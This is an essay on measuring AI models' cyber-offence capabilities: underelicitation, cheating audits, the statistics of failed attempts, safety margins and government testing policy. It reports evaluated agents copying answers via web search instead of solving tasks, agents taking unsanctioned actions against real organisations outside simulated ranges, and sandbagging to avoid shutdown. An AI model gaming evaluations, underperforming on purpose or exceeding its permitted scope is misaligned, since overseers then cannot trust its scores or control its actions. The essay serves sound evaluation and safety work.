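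The 71 cases can't simply be subtracted from the 130 solutions, because each puzzle allowed three attempts and the agent might have solved some of them anyway. Some of the improvement may be real, since web access lets an agent read manuals and learn techniques. Better elicitation is still necessary, but auditing has to improve with it, because a harness that gives a model more options also gives it more ways to get answers without solving the task.

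Cutting off the internet prevents copying answers but may lower the scores of agents that would have used it legitimately. CAISI now lets agents in its hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. AISI has gone further and allowed open internet access, so that agents could find their own tools and work more like real attackers, according to OpenAI (2026). In July 2026 some of those agents went beyond the simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents had been told which systems were off limits, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

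## What a failed test shows: the underelicitation argument

An audit can remove successes that a model didn't earn, but failures are harder to interpret. Developers who treat a model as safe because it did badly on a hacking test are relying on an inability claim, a claim that the model cannot do some dangerous task. Palisade's complaint about underelicitation is part of a wider argument against basing inability claims on low scores.

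### The argument in four steps

1. Every score depends on a harness, a number of attempts and a token budget.
2. Later testers have repeatedly raised the score of the same model by changing these.
3. Attackers can go on improving the setup after the model's release.
4. A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and it cannot by itself support an inability claim.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, because a language model can't attempt a hacking task without some software and some limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

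Good evidence supports step 2. GPT-4o's single-attempt score rose from 26 to 71 of 85 tasks when Palisade changed the harness, and GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's buffer overflow tests rose from 0.02 to 0.71 in Naptime. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found in 2024 that on certain agent tasks, better elicitation made a much larger difference than a newer model version. But researchers are more likely to publish a harness that raised a score than one that didn't, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical change achieves.

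For step 3, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) compares testing a model's abilities to searching for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks before release, but users had found one for almost every recent model within hours or days. Similarly, a few testers with limited time have to predict what everyone else will later get the model to do. Wei and colleagues think hacking is especially open to improvement after release because attackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked and may earn a lot of money if it did. Step 3 applies most fully to open models because nobody can recall them, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still change or withdraw it.

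### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that breaks into a system without help or a leaked answer has shown that it can, even if it fails later tests. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the model may also have been unlucky, run out of tokens, refused the task, or written a correct command in a format the test harness couldn't read. The task itself may also have been broken.

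In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally isolates such code, so this attack alone would not take over a browser with ordinary settings.

How much a failure proves depends on how good the test is. Let d be the probability that the test would bring out the ability if the model had it. A model without the ability always fails, and a model with it fails with probability 1 − d. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by

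1 / (1 − d).

Suppose a tester starts out thinking the model is as likely to have the ability as not. If d is 90%, a failure makes the odds ten to one that the model lacks the ability, so the tester should be about 91% confident that it does. If d is 30%, the tester should be only about 59% confident.

Apollo Research warns that "absence of evidence is not (strict) evidence of absence", but concedes in a footnote that it is technically some evidence. The formula gives the amount, but d is usually a guess because, as Apollo Research points out, there is no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried".

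One way to learn about d is to use a positive control, which means checking whether another model or a person can pass the same test. Both Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so the range is solvable and GPT-5.6 Sol must have failed for some other reason. The harness or the budget may have suited Sol badly, for example.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has no positive control at its highest level, Elite. Its 226 challenges use real software and hardware without planted flaws, so some Elite targets may have no flaw that anyone could exploit. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved an Elite one. Irregular's difficulty labels are also only predictions, and they didn't match Sol's results. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Failing every Elite challenge is therefore weak evidence about the limits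 of either model's ability.

### What ten failures rule out

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, it fails all ten with probability (1 − p)^10. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

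The model could therefore have up to a 26% chance of succeeding on each attempt. At that rate, the chance of twenty attempts all failing is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so an attacker who tried twenty times would have a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once.

More failures lower the possible success rate:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
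| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

But the 99.75% stays the same in every row for an attacker who makes twice as many attempts as the tester. A tester can't rule out that attacker's success with more failed attempts, unless the tester makes more attempts than an attacker could.

A single failed attempt can be misleading. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by AI safety institutes, testers ran two unnamed models repeatedly on 79 InterCode-CTF tasks. Model E solved 39 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same on 45. A tester who tried each task only once could therefore have reported either result on about half the benchmark.

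The 26% is the top of the range, not a best guess. If the tester initially considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the expected rate after ten failures is about 8%, and the chance of at least one success in the next twenty attempts is about 65%. A tester with good reasons to think the model weak would start with a lower estimate and also have a lower one after the ten failures.

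Testing many tasks helps less than it seems to, because the failures limit only the model's average success rate, and an attacker may need only one task that works. If a model fails ten attempts on each of 40 tasks, the 400 failures limit its average success rate to about 0.75%. It could still succeed 26% of the time on one task and never on the other 39, since its average would then be 0.65%.

All of this covers chance alone. It assumes that the attacker uses the tester's harness, and a better harness can matter far more than luck, as GPT-4o's results show. In Palisade's new harness, it solved within five attempts at least 36 tasks that it had failed ten times in the old one. Suppose the harness had made no difference. A task with success rate p would fail ten times and then be solved within five more attempts with probability

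(1 − p)^10 × (1 − (1 − p)^5).

This is at most 4/27, or about 15%, for any value of p. Over 85 tasks, luck would produce at most 13 such solutions on average, whereas Turtayev and colleagues obtained at least 36.

### Could any result count against the argument?

If a model is underelicited on a particular test, some change to the setup will raise its score, and testers can try the likely changes. But no experiment can refute the general claim that a better harness always exists, so critics can fairly object that people could use it to explain away any failure.

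Sometimes the changes don't help. In the joint exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. The testers concluded that Model E was using its tokens unproductively. Both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on Cybench and InterCode-CTF.

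Changing the prompt didn't help either. The testers tried one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and another that included a worked example. On InterCode-CTF, Model E's average score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with the first and 62.8% with the second, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. Palisade's results with Tree of Thoughts were also disappointing.

But when a score stops rising, testers have only learned that the changes they tried have stopped helping. In the joint exercise, testers also used a language model to scan the InterCode-CTF transcripts for problems that the agents hadn't caused. It flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the models usually failed, and in very few of the easy ones. Missing software was about as common and usually occurred in the same runs. More tokens can't supply a missing connection or program, so the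 limit the testers found may have been partly due to their machines.

McFadyen and colleagues found that a score that doesn't improve with one kind of extra resource can still improve with another. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, larger token budgets made almost no difference, but letting models submit several answers and counting the best one raised performance by 14 points on average. On The Last Ones, two of the five models they examined had stopped improving by the token limit, probably for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe weak improvement as "a property of our protocol".

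A score that doesn't improve is good evidence of a model's limit once testers have tried several different kinds of change and checked the failed runs for avoidable errors. The underelicitation argument therefore doesn't explain away every failure.

### Mixed models and inflated scores

The most famous figures for underelicitation, such as Palisade's rise from 29% to 95%, compare different models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* attempts a fairer comparison between the 92% that GPT-4o achieved without o1-preview and an earlier score of 40%, which it also attributes to GPT-4o. But the 40% came from GPT-4, which Yang and colleagues had tested in 2023, before GPT-4o existed.

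With GPT-4o in both harnesses, the score rose from 51% to 93%. The objection reduces the effect from 66 percentage points to about 42, which is still more than enough to support step 2.

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks but copied the answers to 10 of them. The lower bound is then the 30 tasks it solved without copying. If a better harness would let it solve another 5, its real ability is 35 tasks and the reported 40 is too high. If the better harness would add 20, its real ability is 50 and the reported 40 is too low. Cheating and underelicitation affect different tasks, so testers can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

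This objection changes the wording of step 4, but it doesn't support inferring inability from a score of zero, since a model with no successes can't have faked any. It is a more serious problem for step 2, because a new harness may raise a score by making cheating easier, as adding web search did for D-CIPHER. A gain is therefore good evidence of underelicitation only after an audit for cheating.

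### Weaker attackers and ready-made agents

Most criminals can't elicit a model as well as a laboratory can, so a laboratory's best score may overstate the risk from them. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) accept part of this objection in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They say testers may need only limited elicitation for risks from unsophisticated attackers, but should use the best available methods for risks from sophisticated ones.

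However, criminals can use other people's harnesses, and in AI vs. Humans the ready-made Claude Code solved as many tasks as a harness that took about 500 hours to develop. A test of what unsophisticated attackers could do should therefore include at least the best ready-made agents.

Some attackers may even get more capability out of a model than its developer does. Goemans and colleagues point out that a state could train a model on its own secret collection of software flaws, and no outside tester can replicate that training.

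Computing power doesn't spread as easily as software. McFadyen and colleagues suggest looking at results for both low and high budgets, because low budgets indicate what poorly funded attackers could do and high budgets indicate what well-funded ones could do. A low score on a small budget may be a reasonable estimate of what a model offers a poorly funded criminal today, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

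Attackers also can't always retry. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker can take apart a copied program on their own computer a thousand times, but a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a server may block the attacker's address. Wei and colleagues count only one attempt for targets that can't be reset, so the calculation with twenty attempts would greatly overstate the danger to a single company. That calculation is more relevant when an attacker can try once against each of many similar companies.

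### Puzzle skill and damage

Even if testers have underestimated how well models solve puzzles, the models may still be unable to do serious harm. Glazunov and Brand of Project Zero thought that Meta's test had underelicited the models, but also that the models were not yet of much use to security researchers. They warned that poor test methods could lead people to miss a breakthrough in capability.

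These views are consistent because solving Meta's short test programs is a different task from real security research. Glazunov and Brand based their doubts about practical use on their own experience of that research, which is better evidence about usefulness than a low score on somebody else's benchmark. But they were judging the models of June 2024. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests.

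A failed test can also be falsely reassuring, because serious damage may require less skill than the test does. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind assumed that such harm would require stealth at the level of the best humans, and tested the model for related abilities. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth and needed only privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the company over $460 million.

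Hacking is similar, since many criminals need only known flaws and reused passwords. So the difference between solving puzzles and causing damage is a reason for caution about high scores, but it doesn't generally support claims that a model can't do something.

### What an inability claim would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Goemans and colleagues drew up a template for arguing that a model is safe to release because it can't provide dangerous help with hacking. It works down from a broad claim to a test result:

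| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Risk model | The model could make a technical person without security training as effective as an apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure |
| Proxy tasks | Sets of CTF challenges, with thresholds based on what people at each skill level can do |
| Evaluation | With the model's help, the non-expert stays below the apprentice's threshold |

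The low score is part of the last stage. Developers also have to justify each move from one stage to the next, including why they chose these risks, why success on the puzzles would predict success against real infrastructure, and why the threshold is right. Goemans and colleagues suggest beginning with the attacks that require the least skill, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They treat new kinds of attack separately, because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't imagined. For those, developers need to monitor use after release and have a way to take the model offline quickly.

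The template also requires a claim that the testers didn't underelicit the model. Goemans and colleagues divide underelicitation into two kinds: "prosaic underelicitation", where the testers didn't try hard enough, and "sandbagging", where the model deliberately performs badly, for example to avoid being shut down. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag.

To rule out prosaic underelicitation by a sophisticated attacker's standard, testers should improve the prompts, harness and training on a set of development tasks until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings little benefit. Ideally, they should know of no other method that would predictably produce a large gain. An independent reviewer should then examine their records and the transcripts of each run. Wei and colleagues also recommend increasing the number of attempts and turns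 until scores stop rising, and publishing evidence of this plateau.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough, because some attackers may have unpublished methods. They propose a conservative threshold, with enough margin that a later improvement doesn't immediately make the model dangerous. GPT-4o's single-attempt score rose by 53 percentage points between Palisade's baseline and its ReAct agent. If an apprentice would score 80% on a test, and a better harness could add 50 points, the developer would need a score below 30% to claim inability. A margin based on GPT-4o's case may be too large for another model or a harder test, but the evidence offers little support for a margin of five or ten points.

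It is also hard to be confident enough in the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a fragment of the template with seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion is only about 70%. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could help, but when every component is necessary, the conclusion can't be more certain than the least certain component. A tester who is 80% sure of having elicited the model properly can be at most 80% sure of the conclusion, however good the other evidence is.

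An inability claim also has to specify what system it covers and for how long. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its harness, memory and tools. For hacking, that difference could decide whether the claim is true. They also noted that DeepMind assumes that if a model is below its warning threshold, its successors will stay safe until the next scheduled test, while DeepMind's developers work to improve some of the abilities that would make the argument fail. They want a safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

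### The form of the argument that survives

Step 4 needs two corrections. First, the lower bound on a model's ability is its number of genuine successes, which may be less than its score. Second, failures are evidence of inability, and this evidence is stronger when the test was more likely to reveal the ability. A low score can't by itself support the claim that a model lacks an ability, because it doesn't show how likely the test was to reveal it. Testers have to provide evidence of that likelihood separately, allow a margin for later improvements, and limit the claim to a particular system and period.

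A low score doesn't prove that a model has hidden ability, just as it doesn't prove that the model lacks ability. People who say a model is underelicited need a higher audited score from the same model, or failed runs with errors that a better setup would have prevented. Turtayev and colleagues had this evidence for GPT-4o but not for Gemini 1.0.

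## How evaluators can state and use a capability estimate

Evaluators should name the test setup when they state what a model can do. For example, they could write, "With this harness, ten attempts and 20 million tokens per attempt, the model never took over the network, but it got further each time the budget rose." That describes what they saw, and it stays true even if someone later builds a better harness. The broader claim "The model cannot take over a company network" would have to hold for every possible harness and budget, and no tester has tried them all.

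The two wordings can lead to opposite conclusions. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones, its 32-step range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 20 million would have seen only failures, and for several models the first wording would have been false and the second true.

AISI recommends reporting results at several budgets. At each one, testers should give the hardest tasks the model solved and how reliably it solved them. A low score that is still rising as the budget grows suggests that the test ended too early, while a low, flat score suggests a weak model or a problem with the harness that more tokens won't fix. Evaluators who use the label "high-school level" should state whether it is based on the puzzles' intended audience, an expert's opinion or students' results.

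### What a report should disclose

A reader needs about nine facts to interpret a score. The table lists them alongside an example, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison of publicly downloadable models with closed models from large American companies.

| Fact | Why it matters | AISI's open-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions of one model can differ a lot | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
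| Refusals | A refusal looks like a failure | V4-Pro sometimes refused, so AISI repeated those attempts |
| Harness and tools | They can matter more than the model | Not described |
| Attempts | More attempts raise the score | 5 per task, 10 on the range |
| Token budget | The score may still be rising | 2.5 million per attempt, 100 million on the range |
| Cost | It shows who could afford the result | About $46 per range run for GLM-5.2, $1.19 for V4-Pro |
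| Person-hours of elicitation | They show how hard the testers tried | No hours given, and no elicitation specific to these models |
| Excluded tasks | Exclusions can move a score either way | 26 of 96, to allow comparison with older results |
| Cheating audit | Some successes may be copied | Not described |

AISI says elsewhere that it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, which partly fills the last gap. It also handled the excluded tasks well by repeating the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task. Each open model still matched the same closed model.

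Testers seldom publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, although doing so would settle some arguments. Palisade later reported spending five weeks on InterCode-CTF, which is more useful than its earlier descriptions of the effort. AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the open models because it did no special elicitation for them, but it can't know that the underestimate is slight without trying such elicitation.

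### The assessment of Kimi K3

Governments have begun to publish findings hedged in this way. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. On July 23 the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their headline finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models".

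| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | up to 7 of 10 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's account of the results. The institutes had switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure the models' maximum capabilities. They called the results preliminary and said that Kimi K3's hosting had limited them to a few tests. They also gave its overall rating a wider margin of error than other models' ratings because it rested on one benchmark.

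Zero successes against twenty is too large a gap for chance, so the evidence for the comparison is strong. It wouldn't support a claim that Kimi K3 can't develop these exploits, because 41 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 7%, by the calculation in the last section. The institutes wrote that Kimi K3 "failed to develop" them, which describes the test result rather than the limit of its ability.

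For the owner of a badly protected network, the one run that achieved a full takeover matters more than the headline average of 17 steps. That average includes the takeover, so the other nine runs must have averaged about 15. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The institutes also worded this finding carefully, concluding that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access" and listing what the range lacked, such as active defenders.

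UK AISI and CAISI didn't describe the harness, the hours of elicitation, the cost or any check for cheating. Readers can't tell whether they worked as hard on Kimi K3 as on the American models, which AISI had been testing for longer. Differences in elicitation could explain some of the gap between the models, though probably not most of it.

### AISI's elicitation protocol

Testers have to plan and record their work to be able to say how hard they tried. AISI has turned its practice into a checklist for elicitation experiments. A tester begins with a baseline, the score of a plain setup, and decides what kind of analysis the experiment is for. The tester then runs a pilot study on a few tasks to find, with little effort, a broken machine or a prompt that the model misreads before the mistake affects hundreds of runs.

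The tester then improves the setup, first by fixing what AISI calls "egregious failures", such as an agent that can't use one of its tools. Next, the tester adds better tools and prompting techniques until no untried technique seems likely to help. The checklist also covers data leakage and differences between the tasks used for development and those used for scoring. In practice this means reserving some tasks for the final score, which Wei and colleagues did but Palisade did not.

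AISI's researchers report methods that failed as well as those that worked, so colleagues can avoid repeating the failures. If other testers published similar records, that would also correct the bias towards successful harnesses. AISI acknowledges that parts of the work still rely on intuition, and treats its advice on those parts as "evolving norms".

How much elicitation is enough depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill in applying elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and their computing power. To represent a lone criminal, a tester might use the best free agent, simple prompts and $100 per target. To represent a state's hacking service, the tester would need months of engineering, custom training and a budget that rarely runs out. A report could give both results so that readers can use the one for the attacker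 they worry about.

The computing budget is the easiest part to standardise. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it will set by finding the point where a larger budget no longer changes the hardest task a model can solve. A failure below that budget is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task. AISI's rule of thumb is that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. These figures rise faster with task length than AISI's own measurements, in which token use grows at most in proportion to human time. The Last Ones is a more concrete guide, as it would take an expert about 20 hours and took models at least 30 million tokens, or at least 1.5 million per hour of human work.

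International guidance on testing agents is still scattered. The July best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, mentions the design of the harness and the test machine as extra considerations, but refers readers to other documents for the details, including a protocol by METR.

### Elicitation bounties

Even a careful team may miss a method that someone else would find. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Palisade proposed paying outsiders to look for such methods. An evaluator sets the tasks and offers a prize to whoever gets the best performance from an AI system. The pilot was the AI vs. Humans contest, which offered $7,500 in prizes.

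The results were excellent, but recruitment went badly. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most didn't reply. It also invited three researchers and two large AI developers, and one researcher and one developer took part. The other outside teams, including CAI, which tied for the most tasks solved, came without a personal invitation. Only one outside team entered the second contest, Cyber Apocalypse.

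Palisade suspects that the start-ups either serve particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, or build their reputation elsewhere, for example through programmes that pay for reports of real flaws. The prize was also small, since even the full $7,500 would have paid CAI's developers only about $15 an hour for their work on the harness. The pilot was cheap for Palisade because companies and hobbyists had already paid for the work.

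A bounty for risk assessment would need to differ from the pilot, where entrants could choose their own models, so a high score might reflect a better model. To measure underelicitation, the evaluator should fix the model and token budget and pay only for audited scores above a published baseline. Bounties also don't suit unreleased models well, because a developer has good reasons not to give strangers a version without safeguards. A winning harness is also useful to criminals, so the evaluator may have to buy it and keep it private. Bounties are most useful as a check on tests of models that are already public.

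### Safety margins in policies and law

Even a thorough tester will miss something, so developers need a safety margin, which is the gap between the score at which a model would be dangerous and the lower score at which the developer acts. The margin has to cover errors in the test and improvements that other people make afterwards.

The most explicit rules are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it commit to state-of-the-art elicitation. They have to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their risk scenario and test the model with tools and harnesses like those it will have in use. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they also have to apply a safety margin, which should cover uncertainties including underelicitation. The Code doesn't set a numerical size for this margin. Signing is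 voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. METR (2025) has drafted an example company framework based mainly on the Code and put it in the public domain.

Company policies from the same year were less uniform. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a demanding standard for elicitation. The company had to test a model without the safety training that might hide dangerous results, and show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's couldn't get such results from it. But the policy had no formal threshold for hacking, which it listed only as an ability to investigate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework did have thresholds for hacking, and it built the margin into its test schedule by requiring an alert early enough that a model wouldn't reach the critical level before the next test. It said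 little about elicitation beyond that evaluators should try to give models suitable harnesses.

METR's 2024 elicitation guidance has testers sort failures into real ones and "spurious" ones. Spurious failures, such as refusals or misused tools, are ones that a modest amount of further work could fix. The test isn't finished if many failures are spurious, as METR found with o1.

Under all these rules, testers should try hard, but none specifies how large the margin should be in a given case. This is partly unavoidable, because a fair margin depends on the attacker, the test and how fast other people's harnesses are improving.

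### The American benchmarking process

The United States has a secret threshold for the hacking abilities of AI models. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026 to develop a classified process for testing these abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise a licensing system.

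The agencies couldn't simply adopt existing benchmarks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder of a security firm said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that his team considered those tests "useless" by late 2025.

The deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1. Two days later, a White House official said it had been finished on time but didn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers were unhappy about not knowing the rules. By the end of August the NSA had a key role in the testing programme, though its deputy director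 didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to Watson's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the programme's testers elicit models' capabilities well.

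There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, since developers could train models on them and they may reveal unpublished attacks. But the government could publish the number of attempts, the token budget, the hours of elicitation and the size of the margin without describing any of the tasks.

In *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors. This would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. To catch underelicitation, the assessors would have to run the models themselves, because reviewing the NSA's scores wouldn't reveal capabilities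 that its harness had failed to elicit.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that represent the work of an apprentice in computer security. It will add safeguards to any model that can solve 50% of them on the budget of a criminal group willing to spend $85 per target. That budget buys about 100 million tokens at the price AISI paid for two of Anthropic's models. To save money, the developer first tests with 10 million tokens per task.

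The model solves 30 tasks. It had solved 20 of them by 2.5 million tokens and 25 by 5 million, so its score rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of tokens and shows no sign of levelling off.

An AI judge then finds that the model copied the answer in four of its 30 successes. The developer closes the shortcut and reruns those four tasks, and the model solves two of them without copying, which leaves 28 successes. The two lost successes had come early, because copying takes few tokens, so the corrected scores are 18%, 23% and 28%, and the curve is as steep as before.

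The judge also missed one cheat in five in a sample that people checked by hand. If it caught four here, it probably missed about one more among the other 26 successes. The developer should therefore report about 27 genuine successes when describing what the model did, but keep 28 for the safety decision, since overestimating the model by one task is the safer error.

With 100 tasks, chance could easily make the score 9 points too low. The developer's work on the harness had also added 10 points in the previous three months, and outsiders might add as much in the next three. This makes the margin 19 points, so the developer will act at 31% instead of 50%.

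A score of 28% is below 31%, and a hasty developer would stop there and release the model. But going from 10 million to 100 million tokens takes 3.3 doublings. If the trend continues, they add about 17 points, and the attacker would get about 45%. This is still under the danger threshold, so the developer hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. It is well over the 31% limit, though, so the developer can't claim that the model is safe either. Its conclusion might read:

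> On December 1, the model solved 28 of 100 tasks after correction for copied answers. It ran in the harness described below, with safeguards off and 10 million tokens per task. About one of the 28 solutions may still be copied. The score was rising by 5 points with each doubling of the token budget and would reach about 45% at 100 million tokens if the trend continued. With a margin of 19 points, these results do not rule out the 50% threshold. The extra safeguards will apply from release. A test at 100 million tokens will follow by December 15, and a full re-test by March 1.

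The first re-test is urgent because the 45% is the least reliable number in the case. It is extrapolated from a trend measured over two doublings to more than three further doublings. Only the 72 unsolved tasks need the larger budget, so the test would cost at most about $6,100. The developer can lift the extra safeguards until March only if the score stays at or below 31%.

The margin for better harnesses runs out on March 1, because the developer sized it for three months. Some events should bring that date forward. If the price of tokens halves, the criminal group's $85 will buy twice as many, which adds about 5 points here. If somebody publishes a harness that adds more than 10 points, the margin is too small.

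### The costs of caution

Larger margins aren't free. Suppose p is the probability that a model is over the threshold, C is the cost of extra safeguards, and L is the damage they would prevent if it is. The safeguards are worth their cost on average when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If three months of restrictions cost $10 million and would prevent $500 million in damage, they are worthwhile whenever p is above 2%. So a developer can reasonably restrict a model that it believes is probably below the threshold, as in the worked case. The calculation is weak because nobody can estimate L well, and a large enough value would justify restricting every model.

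C is also larger than lost sales, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. The American order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. UK AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, and regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare. A three-month delay that also applied to defenders would use up roughly half of that time, unless it slowed the open models too. Giving approved defenders early access avoids much of this loss, but small organisations are the least likely to be approved.

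False alarms do harm more slowly. If a developer announces for every new model that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, users and officials will learn to ignore the phrase, even when a model is dangerous. Reporting the estimate along with the margin reduces this problem, because readers can then tell a model estimated at 45% from one at 12%.

Missing a dangerous capability does the most harm when anyone can download the model. The developer of a hosted model can start with a moderate margin and correct it later. Moonshot could not have done this with Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and the institutes published their preliminary findings only four days before the planned release. The margin for such a release has to cover every harness that people will build for as long as the model is worth using. Further testing is also more valuable before the release than after. In the worked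 case, a $6,100 test could spare the developer three months of restrictions or give it good grounds for keeping them.
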